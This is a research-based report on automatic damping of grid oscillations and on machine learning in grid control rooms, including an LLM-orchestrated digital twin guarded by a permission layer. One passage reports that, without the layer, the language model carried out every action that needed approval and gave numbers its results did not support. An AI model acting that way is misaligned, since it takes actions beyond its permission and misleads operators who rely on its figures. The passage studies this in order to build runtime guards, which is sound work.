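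This answer is convincing for interactions that planners can foresee and simulate, but less so for a cascade like the one in 2011, when several lines had already tripped and the grid was in a condition that few studies would have included. Using many more schemes to connect data centres and power plants, as some have proposed, would increase the number of combinations to study, and the coordinators would need the staff and models to keep up.

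## How far has automatic damping of grid oscillations come?

A remedial action scheme (RAS) acts when a predefined event occurs, while a damping controller works continuously. It measures a swing in the grid, counteracts it and measures again, up to 60 times a second. Engineers showed in the 1970s that this could damp swings on a full-size grid, and better measurements have since let them avoid the main flaw in that early design. Even so, few controllers that rely on distant measurements seem to have got beyond trials.

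### Swings between distant generators

The generators in an interconnection turn at the same speed only on average. After a disturbance, those in one region may run slightly fast while those in another run slightly slow, and a second or so later this reverses. Power surges back and forth along the lines between the regions. Engineers call each such pattern an inter-area mode.

*PDCI Damping Controller Test Results and Project Summary* (Schoenwald, Pierre and colleagues, 2019) lists five main oscillation modes in the western grid, with frequencies from about 0.2 to 0.8 Hz. The most troublesome is North-South B, in which Alberta swings against British Columbia and the northern United States, which swing against the southern United States. Its frequency is close to 0.4 Hz, so a full swing takes about 2.5 seconds.

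The damping ratio describes how quickly a swing dies away. For a small ratio ζ, each peak is about e^(−2πζ) times as high as the one before. At a ratio of 10%, each peak is 53% as high as the last, and at 2% it is 88% as high. At zero the swing never dies away, and if the ratio is negative the swing grows, possibly until relays start to trip lines.

Poor damping contributed to the breakup of the western grid in August 1996. A small disturbance can also drive a large swing if it repeats at the right frequency. Bonneville Power Administration's *Synchrophasor Technology at BPA* (2019) gives an example from November 2005, when an unstable steam supply made the output of one Alberta plant oscillate by 20 MW and the flow on the lines between Oregon and California oscillated by 160 MW. The main defence in the west is to run long lines well below their capacity, which is expensive.

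A control room's energy management system (EMS) collects most of its measurements every few seconds, too slowly to follow a 2.5-second swing. A phasor measurement unit (PMU) typically reports 60 times a second and stamps each measurement with satellite time. These measurements, called synchrophasors, let a computer compare grid conditions at the same instant in places hundreds of miles apart.

### The first attempt

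The Pacific DC Intertie is a direct-current line from Oregon to southern California. The converters at its ends set the power flow, whereas the flow on an ordinary alternating-current line depends on the whole network around it. The converters can change the flow within hundredths of a second, so the line can counteract grid oscillations.

Engineers at the Bonneville Power Administration (BPA) tried this in 1975, using the power flow on the parallel alternating-current lines as their signal. The north-south swings died away faster, but a quicker oscillation got worse. *Wide-Area Damping Control Using PMU Feedback*, a programme review by Schoenwald, Pierre and Trudnowski (2018), identifies the quicker oscillation as the mode in which British Columbia swings against the United States.

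The signal was at fault because it introduced what control engineers call a right-half-plane zero, as Schoenwald, Pierre and colleagues explain in *Design and Implementation of a Wide-Area Damping Controller*. With such a signal, turning the controller up far enough always makes some oscillation grow. BPA did not put the scheme into service. It returned to the idea in 2007, after several episodes of low damping, and first had researchers work out why the earlier scheme had failed (Schoenwald, Pierre and colleagues, *PDCI Damping Controller Summary of Project Achievements*, 2019).

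### One step of the new controller

BPA, Sandia National Laboratories and Montana Tech began work on a new controller in 2013. Its control law is short:

P(t) = K [f_N(t − τ) − f_S(t − τ)]

- P is the change in the power flowing south on the line, in megawatts.
- f_N and f_S are the frequencies measured in the north and the south, in millihertz (mHz, thousandths of a hertz).
- K is the gain, in megawatts per millihertz.
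- τ is the delay between measuring the frequencies and acting on them.

Suppose the line is scheduled to carry 2,500 MW and the gain is 12 MW per mHz. The northern frequency is 60.004 Hz and the southern is 59.998 Hz, a difference of 6 mHz. The controller adds 12 × 6 = 72 MW, so the line carries 2,572 MW. The extra export puts more load on the northern generators, which slows them, and takes load off the southern ones. Half a swing later, the south is 6 mHz faster and the controller cuts the flow to 2,428 MW.

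The controller may change the flow by at most 125 MW in either direction, just under 4% of the line's capacity of about 3,220 MW. At a gain of 12 MW per mHz, it reaches that limit when the frequencies differ by 10.4 mHz. If the loss of a generator lowers frequency equally in both places, the difference is zero and the controller does nothing, so it does not interfere with the governors.

The PMUs measure voltage angles. A filter turns these into frequencies and weakens anything outside 0.2 to 1.0 Hz. The best place for the southern measurement would have been the far end of the line, but the team used Malin, near the Oregon-California border, to stay within BPA's territory, and accepted somewhat poorer control as a result.

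Delay matters because a push that arrives a quarter of a swing late adds no damping, and a later one makes the swing larger. The 2018 review by Schoenwald and colleagues reports an average total delay of 82 milliseconds, with a range of 69 to 113. The PMU accounts for 44 milliseconds of the average, communication for 16, processing for 11 and sending the command for 11. At 0.4 Hz, a quarter of a swing lasts 625 milliseconds, far longer than the delay.

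The gain also has an upper limit, because too high a gain makes the flow on the direct-current line start to oscillate at about 4 Hz. In their final report, Schoenwald and colleagues estimate that the line would become unstable at a gain near 28. They set half of that, 14, as the highest prudent value and recommend 9 to 12.

### When the controller must switch itself off

The earlier scheme had helped one mode and hurt another, so the team required the new controller to "do no harm". It must not destabilise any part of the grid, even if that means giving up some damping. *Supervisory System for a Wide Area Damping Controller Using PDCI Modulation*, by Pierre, Elliott and colleagues, details the supervisory system that enforces this rule.

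The original design had four PMUs in the north and four in the south, which make 16 possible pairs. For each pair, the system runs a separate copy of the controller, and it sends the line the command from the best pair available. It disables a copy if the incoming data:

- arrive too late, or carry an earlier time stamp than the data before them;
- repeat too many times, which happens when a PMU stops transmitting;
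- come from the north and the south too far apart in time;
- carry a warning from the PMU about its measurements or its clock;
- contain an implausible value, such as a frequency below 59.0 Hz;
- show a lasting oscillation above 1 Hz, outside the controller's range.

When one copy drops out, another takes over. If all 16 drop out, the controller ramps its command down to zero, because a sudden step would itself disturb the grid. A separate watchdog circuit disconnects the controller if the regular signal from either computer stops. Staff can press an emergency stop button, and they need a physical key to connect the controller.

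Each of these runtime guards is simple enough to test by itself. But frequency could actually fall below 59.0 Hz in a severe emergency, and the controller would then switch off. Protection engineers would call this choosing security over dependability.

None of the fast checks measures whether the controller is improving damping. The designers assigned that measurement to a slower computer, which would add a small test signal to the command and check that the grid's response had the right timing. They expected this to take one to three minutes, or at least 24 swings of the North-South B mode, which is long enough for a mode that turned unstable to do a lot of damage.

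### From simulation to the braking test

The team simulated the controller first on a small textbook network and eventually on a model of the western grid with 4,063 generators. One simulation switched on the Chief Joseph brake, a giant resistor in Washington State that can suddenly add 1,400 MW of load, for one second. With its gain set to 12, the controller raised the damping of the North-South B mode from 8.2% to 12.4%. In another simulation, Alberta separated from British Columbia, and the resulting oscillation halved within two swings with the controller but had barely shrunk after seven without it.

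Researchers began open-loop tests on the real line in 2009, before work on the new controller started. Over several years, they ran nearly 100 tests, varying the line's power by a known amount and measuring the response without feeding it back to the line. The prototype later ran in shadow mode at BPA's laboratory.

The team closed the loop in late September 2016. The design paper gives the date as 29 September, but the test log in the final report shows closed-loop runs a day earlier, with the controller limited to 35 and then 50 MW. On the morning of the 29th, the team raised the limit to 125 MW and applied the brake for half a second with the controller on. Eight minutes later, they repeated the pulse with the controller off. The damping ratio was 16.1% with the controller and 11.7% without it. At those ratios, the swing shrinks in three cycles to about 5% of its initial height with the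 controller and about 11% without it.

Over three years the team made six such comparisons.

| Test | Gain, MW/mHz | Damping without controller | Damping with controller | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2016 | 9 | 11.7% | 16.1% | 4.4 |
| September 2016 | 12 | 12.7% | 17.8% | 5.1 |
| May 2017 | 9 | 13.1% | 14.4% | 1.3 |
| May 2017 | 12 | 13.3% | 16.1% | 2.8 |
| May 2018 | 9 | 9.8% | 15.8% | 6.0 |
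| May 2018 | 15 | 10.2% | 16.1% | 5.9 |

Damping improved every time, but the improvement ranged from 1.3 to 6.0 points at the same gain of 9. The final report attributes the scatter to noise and to the grid's already high damping on the test days. Six pairs are too few to show how the benefit depends on the gain.

A bigger limitation is that all six tests took place on a grid with damping of about 10% or more. The controller would matter most when damping is close to zero, but nobody would deliberately put the western grid in that state to test it, so the evidence for those conditions comes from simulations.

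### Did it do no harm?

The results for other modes are mostly reassuring. The controller had no visible effect on the Montana mode. Damping of the slower North-South A mode was slightly worse in two tests and better in one. The final report attributes these differences to other changes on the grid, which is plausible because the line has little influence on that mode.

The British Columbia mode is the one that the 1970s scheme made worse, and there is little field evidence of how the new design affects it. The team had no PMU data from British Columbia. The best available substitute showed a slight improvement, but the final report says the signal may have reflected the Montana mode instead. The claim that the new design has fixed the old problem is therefore based mainly on theory, simulation and the open-loop tests.

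The team also made the line's power oscillate steadily at several frequencies. The controller reduced the oscillation at 0.4 Hz and slightly reduced its effect on the wider grid at 1 Hz, but slightly amplified it at 3 and 5 Hz. Strictly, this amplification breaks the rule about doing no harm, but the practical effect is probably small because oscillations that fast do not travel far from their source.

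### Four weeks unattended

The team had planned to leave the controller running by itself in June 2017, but cancelled the run to give BPA more time for simulations. The controller eventually ran day and night from 24 May to 21 June 2018, with no project member at the converter station.

For those four weeks, the team cut the limit from 125 MW to 25 MW. At a gain of 12, the controller would reach that limit at a frequency difference of only 2.1 mHz. Part of the direct-current line tripped on 1 June and again on 11 June, and the controller responded correctly both times. Damping in the second event was not dramatically better than in a similar event in May, before the team had connected the controller. The month was a good test of whether the controller would misbehave, but it gave little evidence of how much the controller would help.

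### Which controllers are in service?

The 2019 final report still described permanent operation as a future possibility. That October, BPA's presentation listed the controller as a research project, and there seems to be no public record of it entering permanent service since.

Norway's system operator, Statnett, tested a similar idea earlier, in November 2011. It used the difference in voltage angle between two distant places to control a voltage-support device at the Hasle substation. Uhlen, Vanfretti and colleagues (2012) report in *Wide-Area Power Oscillation Damper Implementation and Testing in the Norwegian Transmission Network* that engineers disconnected and reconnected a 420 kV line three times, once with no damping control, once with control based on local measurements and once with control based on distant ones. Control based on distant measurements damped the oscillations better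 than no control, but there were too few tests to establish whether it was better than local control. The device automatically switched back to local measurements if it lost contact with the distant PMUs.

Damping control based on local measurements was already normal practice in Norway. The manufacturer GE reports that two other Statnett devices have kept using oscillation damping since a trial ended in October 2021, but it does not mention distant measurements. A wide-area controller therefore has to outperform a local one that needs no communication network and is already authorized to act.

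China went further and did so earlier. *Operation and Evaluation of the Coordinated HVDC Damping Control System* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2011), written from the dispatch centre of China Southern Power Grid, describes a system that was already operating. It assesses how the system had responded so far, outlines how to run it in normal conditions and during accidents, and suggests changes to its settings and logic. The system seems to have been in routine use, though it is unclear whether it still runs in that form. The Chinese and Norwegian work also contradicts the American team's statement that its controller was the first of its kind in the world. The team's narrower claim that the controller was the first in North America fits the evidence better.

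Italy probably has the most active current project. In December 2017, an oscillation at 0.293 Hz grew across continental Europe and lasted about ten minutes, after two generators disconnected one after the other while load was unusually light. The Italian system operator, Terna, has since worked with American researchers on a controller that adjusts synchronous condensers, large spinning machines that support voltage.

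Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Field Implementation of Wide-area Damping Control System in Large-scale Power Grids*, tested that controller's hardware against a simulated grid. Its built-in delay was about 600 milliseconds, seven times that of the American controller and more than a sixth of an oscillation cycle at 0.293 Hz. The software therefore has to correct for the delay, and in the tests it still worked with another 600 milliseconds added. When data went missing at random, the controller tolerated losses of up to 90% with UDP, which does not wait for lost data, but less than 10% with TCP, which resends it.

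Field work followed, and *Deployment and Operational Experience of an Adaptive Wide-Area Damping Controller* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents the team's results. The phrase "operational experience" suggests more than a brief trial, but it does not show whether Terna relies on the controller when deciding how much power its lines may carry.

### From a successful trial to routine authority

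The biggest difference between a trial and routine service is probably whether the grid relies on the controller. During the American tests, operators kept power flows within their usual limits, so the grid did not need the extra damping. If the controller had switched off, the grid would have returned to its normal state, so "switch off when in doubt" was a safe rule.

The main economic benefit would come from sending more power over the lines between Oregon and California, and planners could allow that only if they counted on the controller to work. Losing the controller would then leave the grid with too little damping until operators reduced the flow. The owner would need a procedure for that, as the Jim Bridger plant has for the loss of its RAS. The controller would also need protection against the failure of any single part. Its sixteen pairs of measurements do not provide this, because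 every command goes to the same direct-current line. If that line trips, its power moves to the parallel lines just as the damping disappears.

In *Wide-Area Damping Control Proof-of-Concept Demonstration* (June 2017), Schoenwald listed the work still needed before the controller could become operational. It included longer tests, cyber security modelled on that used for RAS, and a design for times when the line is already at its limit. The team also had to build a separate unit to test every mode of the controller, a display for operators, and models that other western utilities could use in their own studies. It would then have to seek approval from the Western Electricity Coordinating Council (WECC), the regional reliability body. The four-week run covered part of the longer testing. Much of the remaining work is slow institutional work that a better control law would not have sped up.

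Automatic generation control (AGC) took over a job that dispatchers were already doing by hand, but nobody can damp a 0.4 Hz swing manually. Operators can only reduce the flow that makes swings dangerous, and in 2019 BPA was still writing instructions telling its dispatchers what to do when damping was low. The damping controller therefore had no established human routine to replace and no record of human performance to be compared with.

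BPA did give automatic authority to another system that uses synchrophasors, a RAS that estimates the risk of voltage instability in real time and switches equipment at several substations. WECC approved it as a safety net in 2015, it began operating in May 2017, and WECC approved it as a wide-area protection scheme in 2018. Using distant measurements evidently did not in itself rule out automatic authority. The RAS fitted a category that already had reviewers and rules, and WECC approved it in stages. A damping controller could perhaps follow a similar path, running at its full 125 MW for some years before planners relied on it to raise any line's limit.

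## What does machine learning do in control rooms today?

Engineers wrote the rules for all the controls described so far. Control rooms now also run software that learned its behaviour from data. They use it mainly to predict things nobody has a good formula for, such as when owners will charge their batteries, and to search large amounts of text.

The core calculations have changed much less. *Generative AI for Power Grid Operations* (Choi, Jain and colleagues, 2024) reports that conventional state estimation already solves about 99.9% of cases, typically within 60 seconds. A machine-learning replacement would therefore have little to improve in most transmission control rooms.

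Texas and California have some of the better-documented tools. The table draws on ERCOT's 2025 paper and on accounts of a project that CAISO's *2025 Year in Review* still called a pilot.

| Tool | What goes in | What comes out | Who acts on it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERCOT battery forecast | Operational data | Energy stored in batteries, up to a week ahead | ERCOT staff | Running by August 2025 |
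| ERCOT large-load forecast | Operational data | Demand from large flexible customers, up to a week ahead | ERCOT staff | Running by August 2025 |
| ERCOT price check | Dispatch inputs and real-time prices | Suspicious prices and their likely causes | Market validation team | In development in August 2025 |
| CAISO outage review | Outage requests, past outages, procedures | A nightly report with warnings | Outage reviewers | In production in 2026 |

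### Forecasts and price checks in Texas

ERCOT forecasts the charge in each battery as well as the total, because a battery that is empty at sunset can't help, whatever its rated power. A second tool forecasts large flexible loads, such as cryptocurrency mines, which can cut their demand quickly. Both tools update every hour and forecast two hours ahead in five-minute steps, and a day and a week ahead in hourly steps. The main forecast is the average of seven kinds of model, and a separate neural network adds a forecast for some extreme weather. Staff view the results on an internal website, which makes both tools advisory.

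The price check was less advanced. ERCOT's existing check used fixed rules, took a lot of time, and could miss a problem for more than six months, long after prices had become final. ERCOT had found that most price anomalies came from wrong data in the inputs to security-constrained economic dispatch (SCED).

The same paper has a much longer list of proposals. Learned models might predict generator failures, trace an oscillation to its source or correct the estimate of the grid's inertia, and a language model might recommend load shedding in an emergency. ERCOT calls its assessment of the main list preliminary, so these proposals are not evidence of what its control room uses.

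### How a forecast error moves generators

SCED reads its load forecast directly, so errors in a learned forecast can move power plants even though the model never issues a command.

Suppose load is 30,000 MW at 11:10 and stays there, but the model predicts 30,500 MW for 11:15. SCED finds the cheapest way to produce another 500 MW and raises the base points of several plants. ERCOT sends these instructions without anyone approving them. A PJM dispatcher would have to approve the solution, but might not notice anything unusual about a rise of that size.

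The plants ramp up by 100 MW a minute, which creates a surplus. The area control error (ACE) becomes positive, and automatic generation control (AGC) starts to lower the output of the units it controls. The next table uses the 80-second time constant from the earlier AGC example and assumes all units follow their instructions perfectly.

| Time | Added by dispatch | Removed by AGC | Remaining surplus (ACE) |
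|---|---|---|---|
| 11:11 | 100 MW | 30 MW | 70 MW |
| 11:13 | 300 MW | 181 MW | 119 MW |
| 11:15 | 500 MW | 370 MW | 130 MW |
| 11:20, if the next forecast is also 500 MW too high | 500 MW | 497 MW | 3 MW |

While the plants are ramping, ACE levels off near 133 MW, which is the ramp rate multiplied by the time constant. An operator watching ACE would see only about a quarter of the forecast error. AGC cancels the rest by lowering some units' output while dispatch raises the output of others.

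This uses up AGC's capacity to respond to anything else. If its units could reduce output by only 300 MW, they would reach their limit shortly after 11:14, and the surplus at 11:15 would be 200 MW. A correct forecast in the next run would lower the base points again and let the AGC units return to their normal positions. An error in a longer-range forecast can do more lasting damage, because it may lead to unneeded plants being started.

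A conventional forecast with the same error would have the same effect, as would an operator who biased the load forecast by 500 MW. CAISO's operators often make larger adjustments, but CAISO publishes each one with a reason, whereas a model's error enters the dispatch without anyone deciding on it. The 500 MW case is hypothetical, and ERCOT does not attribute its price anomalies to learned forecasts, but its finding about bad inputs shows that wrong numbers do reach the market.

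### Outage review in California

CAISO reviews requests to take generators and lines out of service, both for its own grid and as reliability coordinator for much of the West. It receives more than 500 new generation requests and 200 transmission requests a day, and reviewing them takes about 40 staff hours. These figures come from *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*, Khuhro's summary of a 2026 conference panel at which CAISO presented. Khuhro is an executive at Open Access Technology International (OATI), which supplies CAISO's outage software.

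OATI's tool, Genie, divides the review among several agents, which are programs built on language models. CAISO staff were testing four of them one at a time in July 2025, according to Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot*. One kind of agent scans requests and their free-text notes for terms in CAISO's dictionary and flags possible discrepancies. Another searches past outages for cases with similar equipment, locations and procedures. Others compile the nightly reports. An OATI vice-president told Latitude Media that the company is "not really doing predictions here."

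By the time of the 2026 panel, Genie was in production and analysing more than 500 next-day requests in under eight minutes each night. Reviewers see the evidence behind each recommendation and make the final decision. The published results are about speed, but Khuhro does not say how many problems Genie missed or give a new figure for staff time to compare with the 40 hours.

Much of this work takes place the day before an outage, so the control room's contingency analysis can still catch a mistake that the reviewer misses. But reviewers could start to read requests less closely when Genie's report has no warnings, which would be automation bias.

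National Grid's in-house assistant, GridGPT, is further from grid control. Utility Analytics Week's *Building a Utility-Native AI Platform with National Grid's GridGPT* (2026) describes it as helping employees analyze data, summarize documents and do research.

### A language model that needs permission

Researchers have gone further in prototypes. Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos (2026), in *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin*, connected a language model to a digital twin of the Greek transmission network. A digital twin is a simulated copy of a real system that uses measurements from it. If an operator asks what would happen if a certain line failed at 6 p.m., the assistant works as follows:

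1. The language model picks one of nine permitted tools and fills in the details, in this case the line and the hour. It cannot run code or reach the database itself.
2. A separate layer of ordinary software checks that the tool is on the list and that the details are valid.
3. Simulating a line outage requires approval, so the layer stops and asks the operator. The approval works once, covers only that tool and those details, and expires after five minutes by default.
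4. A conventional solver calculates the power flows without the line and counts the limits they would break, such as voltages more than 5% from their normal value. If the solver fails, the assistant reports that no result is available, instead of reporting zero violations.
5. The layer turns the results into numbered facts. The language model writes the answer but refers to each fact by its label, and the layer inserts the figure. If the model writes a number itself, the layer withholds the answer and shows a summary of the solver's results.

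The layer is a runtime guard for a language model and logs every step. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) cites one expert who said most utilities would be unable to trace an AI system's inputs, actions and reasons afterwards.

None of the nine tools can open a breaker or change a generator's output. The three that need the operator's approval are the outage simulation and two tools that start forecasts. The approval step therefore protects less than it might seem to, because it only allows a calculation to run.

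Mylonas and colleagues tested the assistant on 118 tasks, five times each. Some tasks included false instructions, corrupted data or failed services. The assistant succeeded in 93.7% of the 590 runs, and the layer enforced its rules in every run. When tested without the layer, the same language model carried out all 45 actions that should have needed approval, and only 39% of its answers had numbers that the results supported.

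The layer can't catch the failures that remained. In 11 of the 310 runs that tested ordinary questions, the model chose the wrong data or details, such as a forecast of generation instead of load, or the neighbouring hour, so it gave genuine numbers for a different question. In three other runs, the task called for simulating the loss of two lines, but the model proposed only one. The layer held the proposal for approval as written, so a person would have had to notice the missing line.

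Nobody has shown yet that operators would notice when an answer is based on the wrong data. The tests used no live control room, and a program played the operator and gave the approvals. The team's next study will put people in a simulated control room and measure, among other things, whether they catch such answers.

The network model is also simple. It has 35 connection points and divides the measured national load equally among 20 of its loads, even though cities use far more power than small towns. The solver's answer is therefore precise only for an approximation of the real grid.

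### eGridGPT and its simulator

The US National Renewable Energy Laboratory (NREL), now the National Laboratory of the Rockies, has a more ambitious design called eGridGPT. The software would read procedures, suggest actions, test them in a simulator and recommend the best one. Choi, Jain and colleagues write in *eGridGPT* (2024) that an operator makes the decision because the software "is not legally accountable" and cannot carry out its own suggestions.

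Its simulator is much more realistic than the Greek one. It runs a commercial energy management system (EMS) with a model of the Western Interconnection that contains 8,387 substations, and it can replay years of historical data. The language model can also write short programs to call other tools, which makes it more flexible than an assistant with nine fixed tools but harder to check in advance.

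In a modest published test, Choi and colleagues had a language model match equipment names in an EMS model with the different names that planners use for the same equipment. They then simulated one event with the matched model and got power flows and frequencies close to those from the EMS version. Automating the matching could save engineers tedious work, but the test did not assess the quality of advice to an operator.

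A sample exchange in slides from NREL (2025) shows why the wording of an answer matters. The question is how much more power a transmission path could carry. The path is carrying 2,453 MW and is rated for 3,675 MW, so it could carry 1,222 MW more. The sample answer is that the path "can increase to 1,224 MW". The number is 2 MW too high, and "to" should be "by", since the answer read literally would mean cutting the flow in half. A layer like the Greek one could correct the number but not the word "to", because the language model still writes the text around the figures.

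The slides list the fully automated combination of eGridGPT and the simulator as a next step. Argonne National Laboratory's GridMind, which the lab describes as a "co-pilot" for operators, has a similar design. Its developers ran it on standard test networks instead of live measurements, according to Mylonas and colleagues.

### Screening more contingencies

Conventional contingency analysis can already test thousands of single failures in one run. Finding the cheapest dispatch that would survive any one of them takes longer, and ERCOT has to limit the scope of such studies in real time. It has proposed using machine learning to speed them up.

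The Greek project includes a small working model that uses the next day's hourly load and scheduled generation to predict whether the grid could withstand the loss of a line. The model is a random forest, which combines the results of many decision trees, and the researchers trained it on full power-flow calculations for every line outage. Such a screening tool can help engineers find the risky hours, but if it wrongly classifies an hour as safe, they might never run the full calculation that would reveal the error.

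The US Department of Energy (DOE) is paying for a much larger effort under the Genesis Mission, its national programme for AI in research. Brookhaven National Laboratory's *Brookhaven Lab to Lead $14M AI Project for Nation's Electric Grid* describes a three-year project whose partners include New York's system operator and the utility Con Edison. They want a model that can simulate a billion scenarios in 24 hours. It is mainly meant to help planners study the effects of connecting new loads, so it would mostly inform decisions made long before real time.

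Other Genesis work is closer to the control room. DOE wants AI to make decisions about the grid 20 to 100 times faster, and a team led by Arizona State University will develop reliability tools with grid operators, according to ASU News' *ASU awarded DOE Genesis Mission grant for electrical grid reliability research* (2026). The programme's first awards, in July 2026, went to nearly 300 projects across many sciences. These teams will design and demonstrate research methods as a basis for later investment (NLR, 2026), so any resulting control-room tools are probably some years away.

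## Why do operators want machine learning to stay advisory?

Most machine-learning tools in control rooms are new, which might be reason enough for utilities not to let them act on the grid. NERC gives a more lasting reason in its 2024 white paper on machine learning, which is that the operator should have the final input.

NERC's survey for the paper drew 47 voluntary responses, so it is a weak guide to what operators in general think. Nearly all the respondents agreed that the tools need humans, but almost half doubted that they would notice if a tool gave them a bad answer. This is a problem for NERC's position, because catching bad answers is much of the human's job.

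### What operators say themselves

Some of the fullest statements from operators come from *Being in Control* (Svensson, 2025), which draws on questionnaires from 15 staff of Nordic transmission system operators and interviews with 18 people who had experience of control rooms for grids, hydroelectric plants or nuclear plants. The questionnaire asked about automation and support tools in general, so respondents were not thinking only of machine learning.

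Their main complaint was unreliable software. Nine of the 15 were dissatisfied with their current tools and four were satisfied. One described "a lot of frustration when complicated systems spit out the wrong answers". Another wrote that tools usually go into use before anyone has fully tested them, and that training is sometimes learning by doing. A third complained that bugs take too long to fix. Poor data also adds work. One respondent spent much of the day checking forecasts of production and consumption, and expected more of this as automation increased.

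They also worried about losing skills. "Will we keep the manual fallback procedures fresh, or will we forget?" one analyst asked. An engineer expected operators to take over mainly when automated systems fail, which would require more training for rare events. One interviewee pointed out that operators now get much of their training by making decisions on shift, and would lose that practice if a computer made the decisions. An advisory tool could have the same effect more slowly if operators stop working out their own answers before they read the tool's.

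Yet nine of the 15 respondents were optimistic about tools with more automation, and only three were not. Twelve expected such tools to make their work more efficient, and nobody disagreed. The Nordic market is moving from hourly to 15-minute trading periods, and one respondent wrote that everything has to be automated because staff cannot repeat today's manual work every 15 minutes. Another complained that operators double-check everything and would rather calculate once and trust the result. Even the respondent frustrated by wrong answers thought operators would accept more automation if it were more reliable.

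These operators object to software that fails, and most of their objections would weaken if it stopped failing. Fifteen people are too few to represent the profession, but their answers give little support to the idea that operators oppose automatic authority on principle.

### What others say for them

Accountability comes up more often in statements by organisations, suppliers and researchers. Khuhro, whose company sells CAISO its outage-review tool, lists "Human-in-the-loop by design, so the operator keeps final authority" among the things that make AI suitable for the energy industry. This reassures buyers and leaves the decision with their staff, whoever turns out to be legally liable. *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers* (2026) says that European grids need human oversight to comply with the EU's AI Act.

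System operators as organisations are more cautious about the timing of AI adoption than about the principle. PJM (2024) wrote that AI's potential "will not be fully realized overnight" and listed five core needs that a company has to address first. A brief from the International System Operator Network (ISON, 2024) describes research on AI as "automated decision support" for operations and planning.

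*AI in the Control Room*, by the training company HSI, warns that NERC's cyber security standards were not written for AI that teaches itself or receives frequent updates, so a utility has to decide who approves each model and how to track the changes. An operator who has learned over several months where a model tends to go wrong may also have to start again after an update.

A columnist for RTO Insider feared "importing stochastic behavior into systems designed for determinism". This is a reasonable worry about language models, which often choose their words partly at random. It applies less to a typical forecasting or screening model, which gives the same output for the same inputs. Unfamiliar inputs are the harder problem for such a model.

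Anderson and colleagues at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) have tried to explain operators' caution by their background. They say American operators have usually come from line and substation crews or from running reactors and ships' power systems. In their account, engineers tend to like new tools, whereas operators are sceptical of them and demand extreme consistency and reliability. This contrast is probably too simple, since one of Svensson's respondents complained that the industry was "very conservative".

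A larger survey also suggests a fair amount of interest in machine learning. *A Pioneering Roadmap for ML-Driven Algorithmic Advancements in Electrical Networks* (2024) surveyed about 110 experts, roughly half of them from system operators and utilities and the rest from suppliers and universities. Five percent said machine learning was already used to help with unplanned emergencies, and another 60% gave this use medium or high priority. Forty-eight percent said it was already used to forecast demand and small-scale generation.

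### What an operator needs from an explanation

Operators often object that a learned model cannot provide an explanation, but this objection doesn't specify what the explanation would have to contain. Anderson and colleagues describe how an experienced operator reaches a decision. Alarms and displays provide cues that suggest a familiar pattern of events, and the operator checks that pattern by running a simulation, mentally or on a computer, before acting. A tool that gives only a recommendation omits these steps.

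*A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* (Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues, 2022) works through an example in which contingency analysis shows that losing one line would pull the voltage at a substation down to 80% of normal. Under the operations manual, the operator has 15 minutes to fix this and may disconnect customers if the voltage might collapse. The operator finds no capacitor nearby and asks for the one available generator to start, but the voltage would still be below 92%. There are no other generators in the area, so the operator has to disconnect some customers at the substation.

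A learned tool might also recommend disconnecting customers there. To judge that advice, the operator would need to know roughly what the next table contains.

| What the operator needs | In this example |
|---|---|
| The violated limit | Losing the line would cut the voltage to 80%, below the 90% limit |
| The expected effect | The voltage after the action, and any new violations it would cause |
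| The alternatives | No capacitor nearby, and one generator that is not enough by itself |
| The tool's confidence | How often it has been right in cases like this |
| Familiarity | Whether its training data included this line loss at a similar load |

Developers often explain learned models with feature attribution, which divides a model's output among its inputs. A popular method called SHAP uses a calculation from game theory. It reveals the inputs one at a time, measures how much each one changes the model's expected output, and averages each input's effect over every possible order.

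Suppose a model estimates the risk of low voltage from only two inputs, and all four combinations in the next table are equally common.

| | Nearby generator off | Nearby generator on |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy load | 80% | 20% |
| Light load | 20% | 0% |

The average risk is 30%. Today the load is heavy and the generator is off, so the model's estimate is 80%. If SHAP reveals the generator first, the expected risk rises from 30% to 50%, an increase of 20 points. If it reveals the load first, the expected risk is already 50%, and the generator then adds 30 points. The average of the two is:

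½ × (20 + 30) = 25 points

By symmetry the load also gets 25 points, and together they account for the difference between 30% and 80%.

The SHAP attribution correctly describes the model's arithmetic, but an operator could easily misread it. Starting the generator would lower the model's estimate by 60 percentage points, from 80% to 20%, which is more than twice the generator's SHAP value. The attribution also omits the voltage limit, the alternatives and whether the training data included a similar case. It is more useful to the engineers who build the model, who can use it, for example, to find out whether the model depends heavily on an input that should not matter.

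Operators cannot check the whole optimisation in security-constrained economic dispatch (SCED) either, but the program can list the limits that determined the answer. In the earlier two-unit example, the limit on the line from unit 1 made power $3 more expensive on the customers' side, and an engineer could raise the limit and run the program again to see what changed. Operators trust SCED without fully understanding each result because they can examine it in terms they use every day.

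A learned tool could offer much of this if its developers tested each recommendation with a conventional power-flow calculation. The calculation would identify the violated limit and the expected effect, and let the operator compare alternatives. It would not show how reliable the tool is in unfamiliar conditions, which is especially hard to measure for rare events. SCED follows a programmed rule, so it has less of this problem as long as its inputs and network model are right.

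### Trials of recommendation tools

The PNNL team tested a prototype called ACAT, which uses a neural network to help recommend fixes for violations found by contingency analysis. The published pilot had one participant, who was hardly a typical shift operator. He had experience of control rooms and several utilities, but *Operator Insights and Usability Evaluation of Machine Learning Assistance* (Wenskovitch, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) reports that he was working as a research engineer and held a doctorate in power systems.

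After a training session, he solved seven scenarios on a simulated grid with 118 connection points, each with and without ACAT's advice. The researchers recorded his times, actions and heartbeat, and asked after each trial how much he trusted ACAT or the written procedures. He was slower with ACAT in four scenarios and faster in three, one of which he solved from memory. In five of the seven he trusted ACAT less than the procedures on every measure, with average ratings of about 2 out of 5 for ACAT and 3 for the procedures.

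An operator who tested ACAT said that interpreting its advice took longer than solving the problem without it. ACAT identified places on the grid by number, while operators know substations by name. It recommended cutting off customers too often, although he solved every scenario without doing so, and it never suggested switching a line or starting an idle power plant.

In one medium-difficulty scenario, his solution with ACAT required smaller changes to the grid than his solution without it. Wenskovitch and colleagues took this as a sign that the tool helped despite his distrust. But he had already solved that scenario without ACAT, so practice may explain the improvement.

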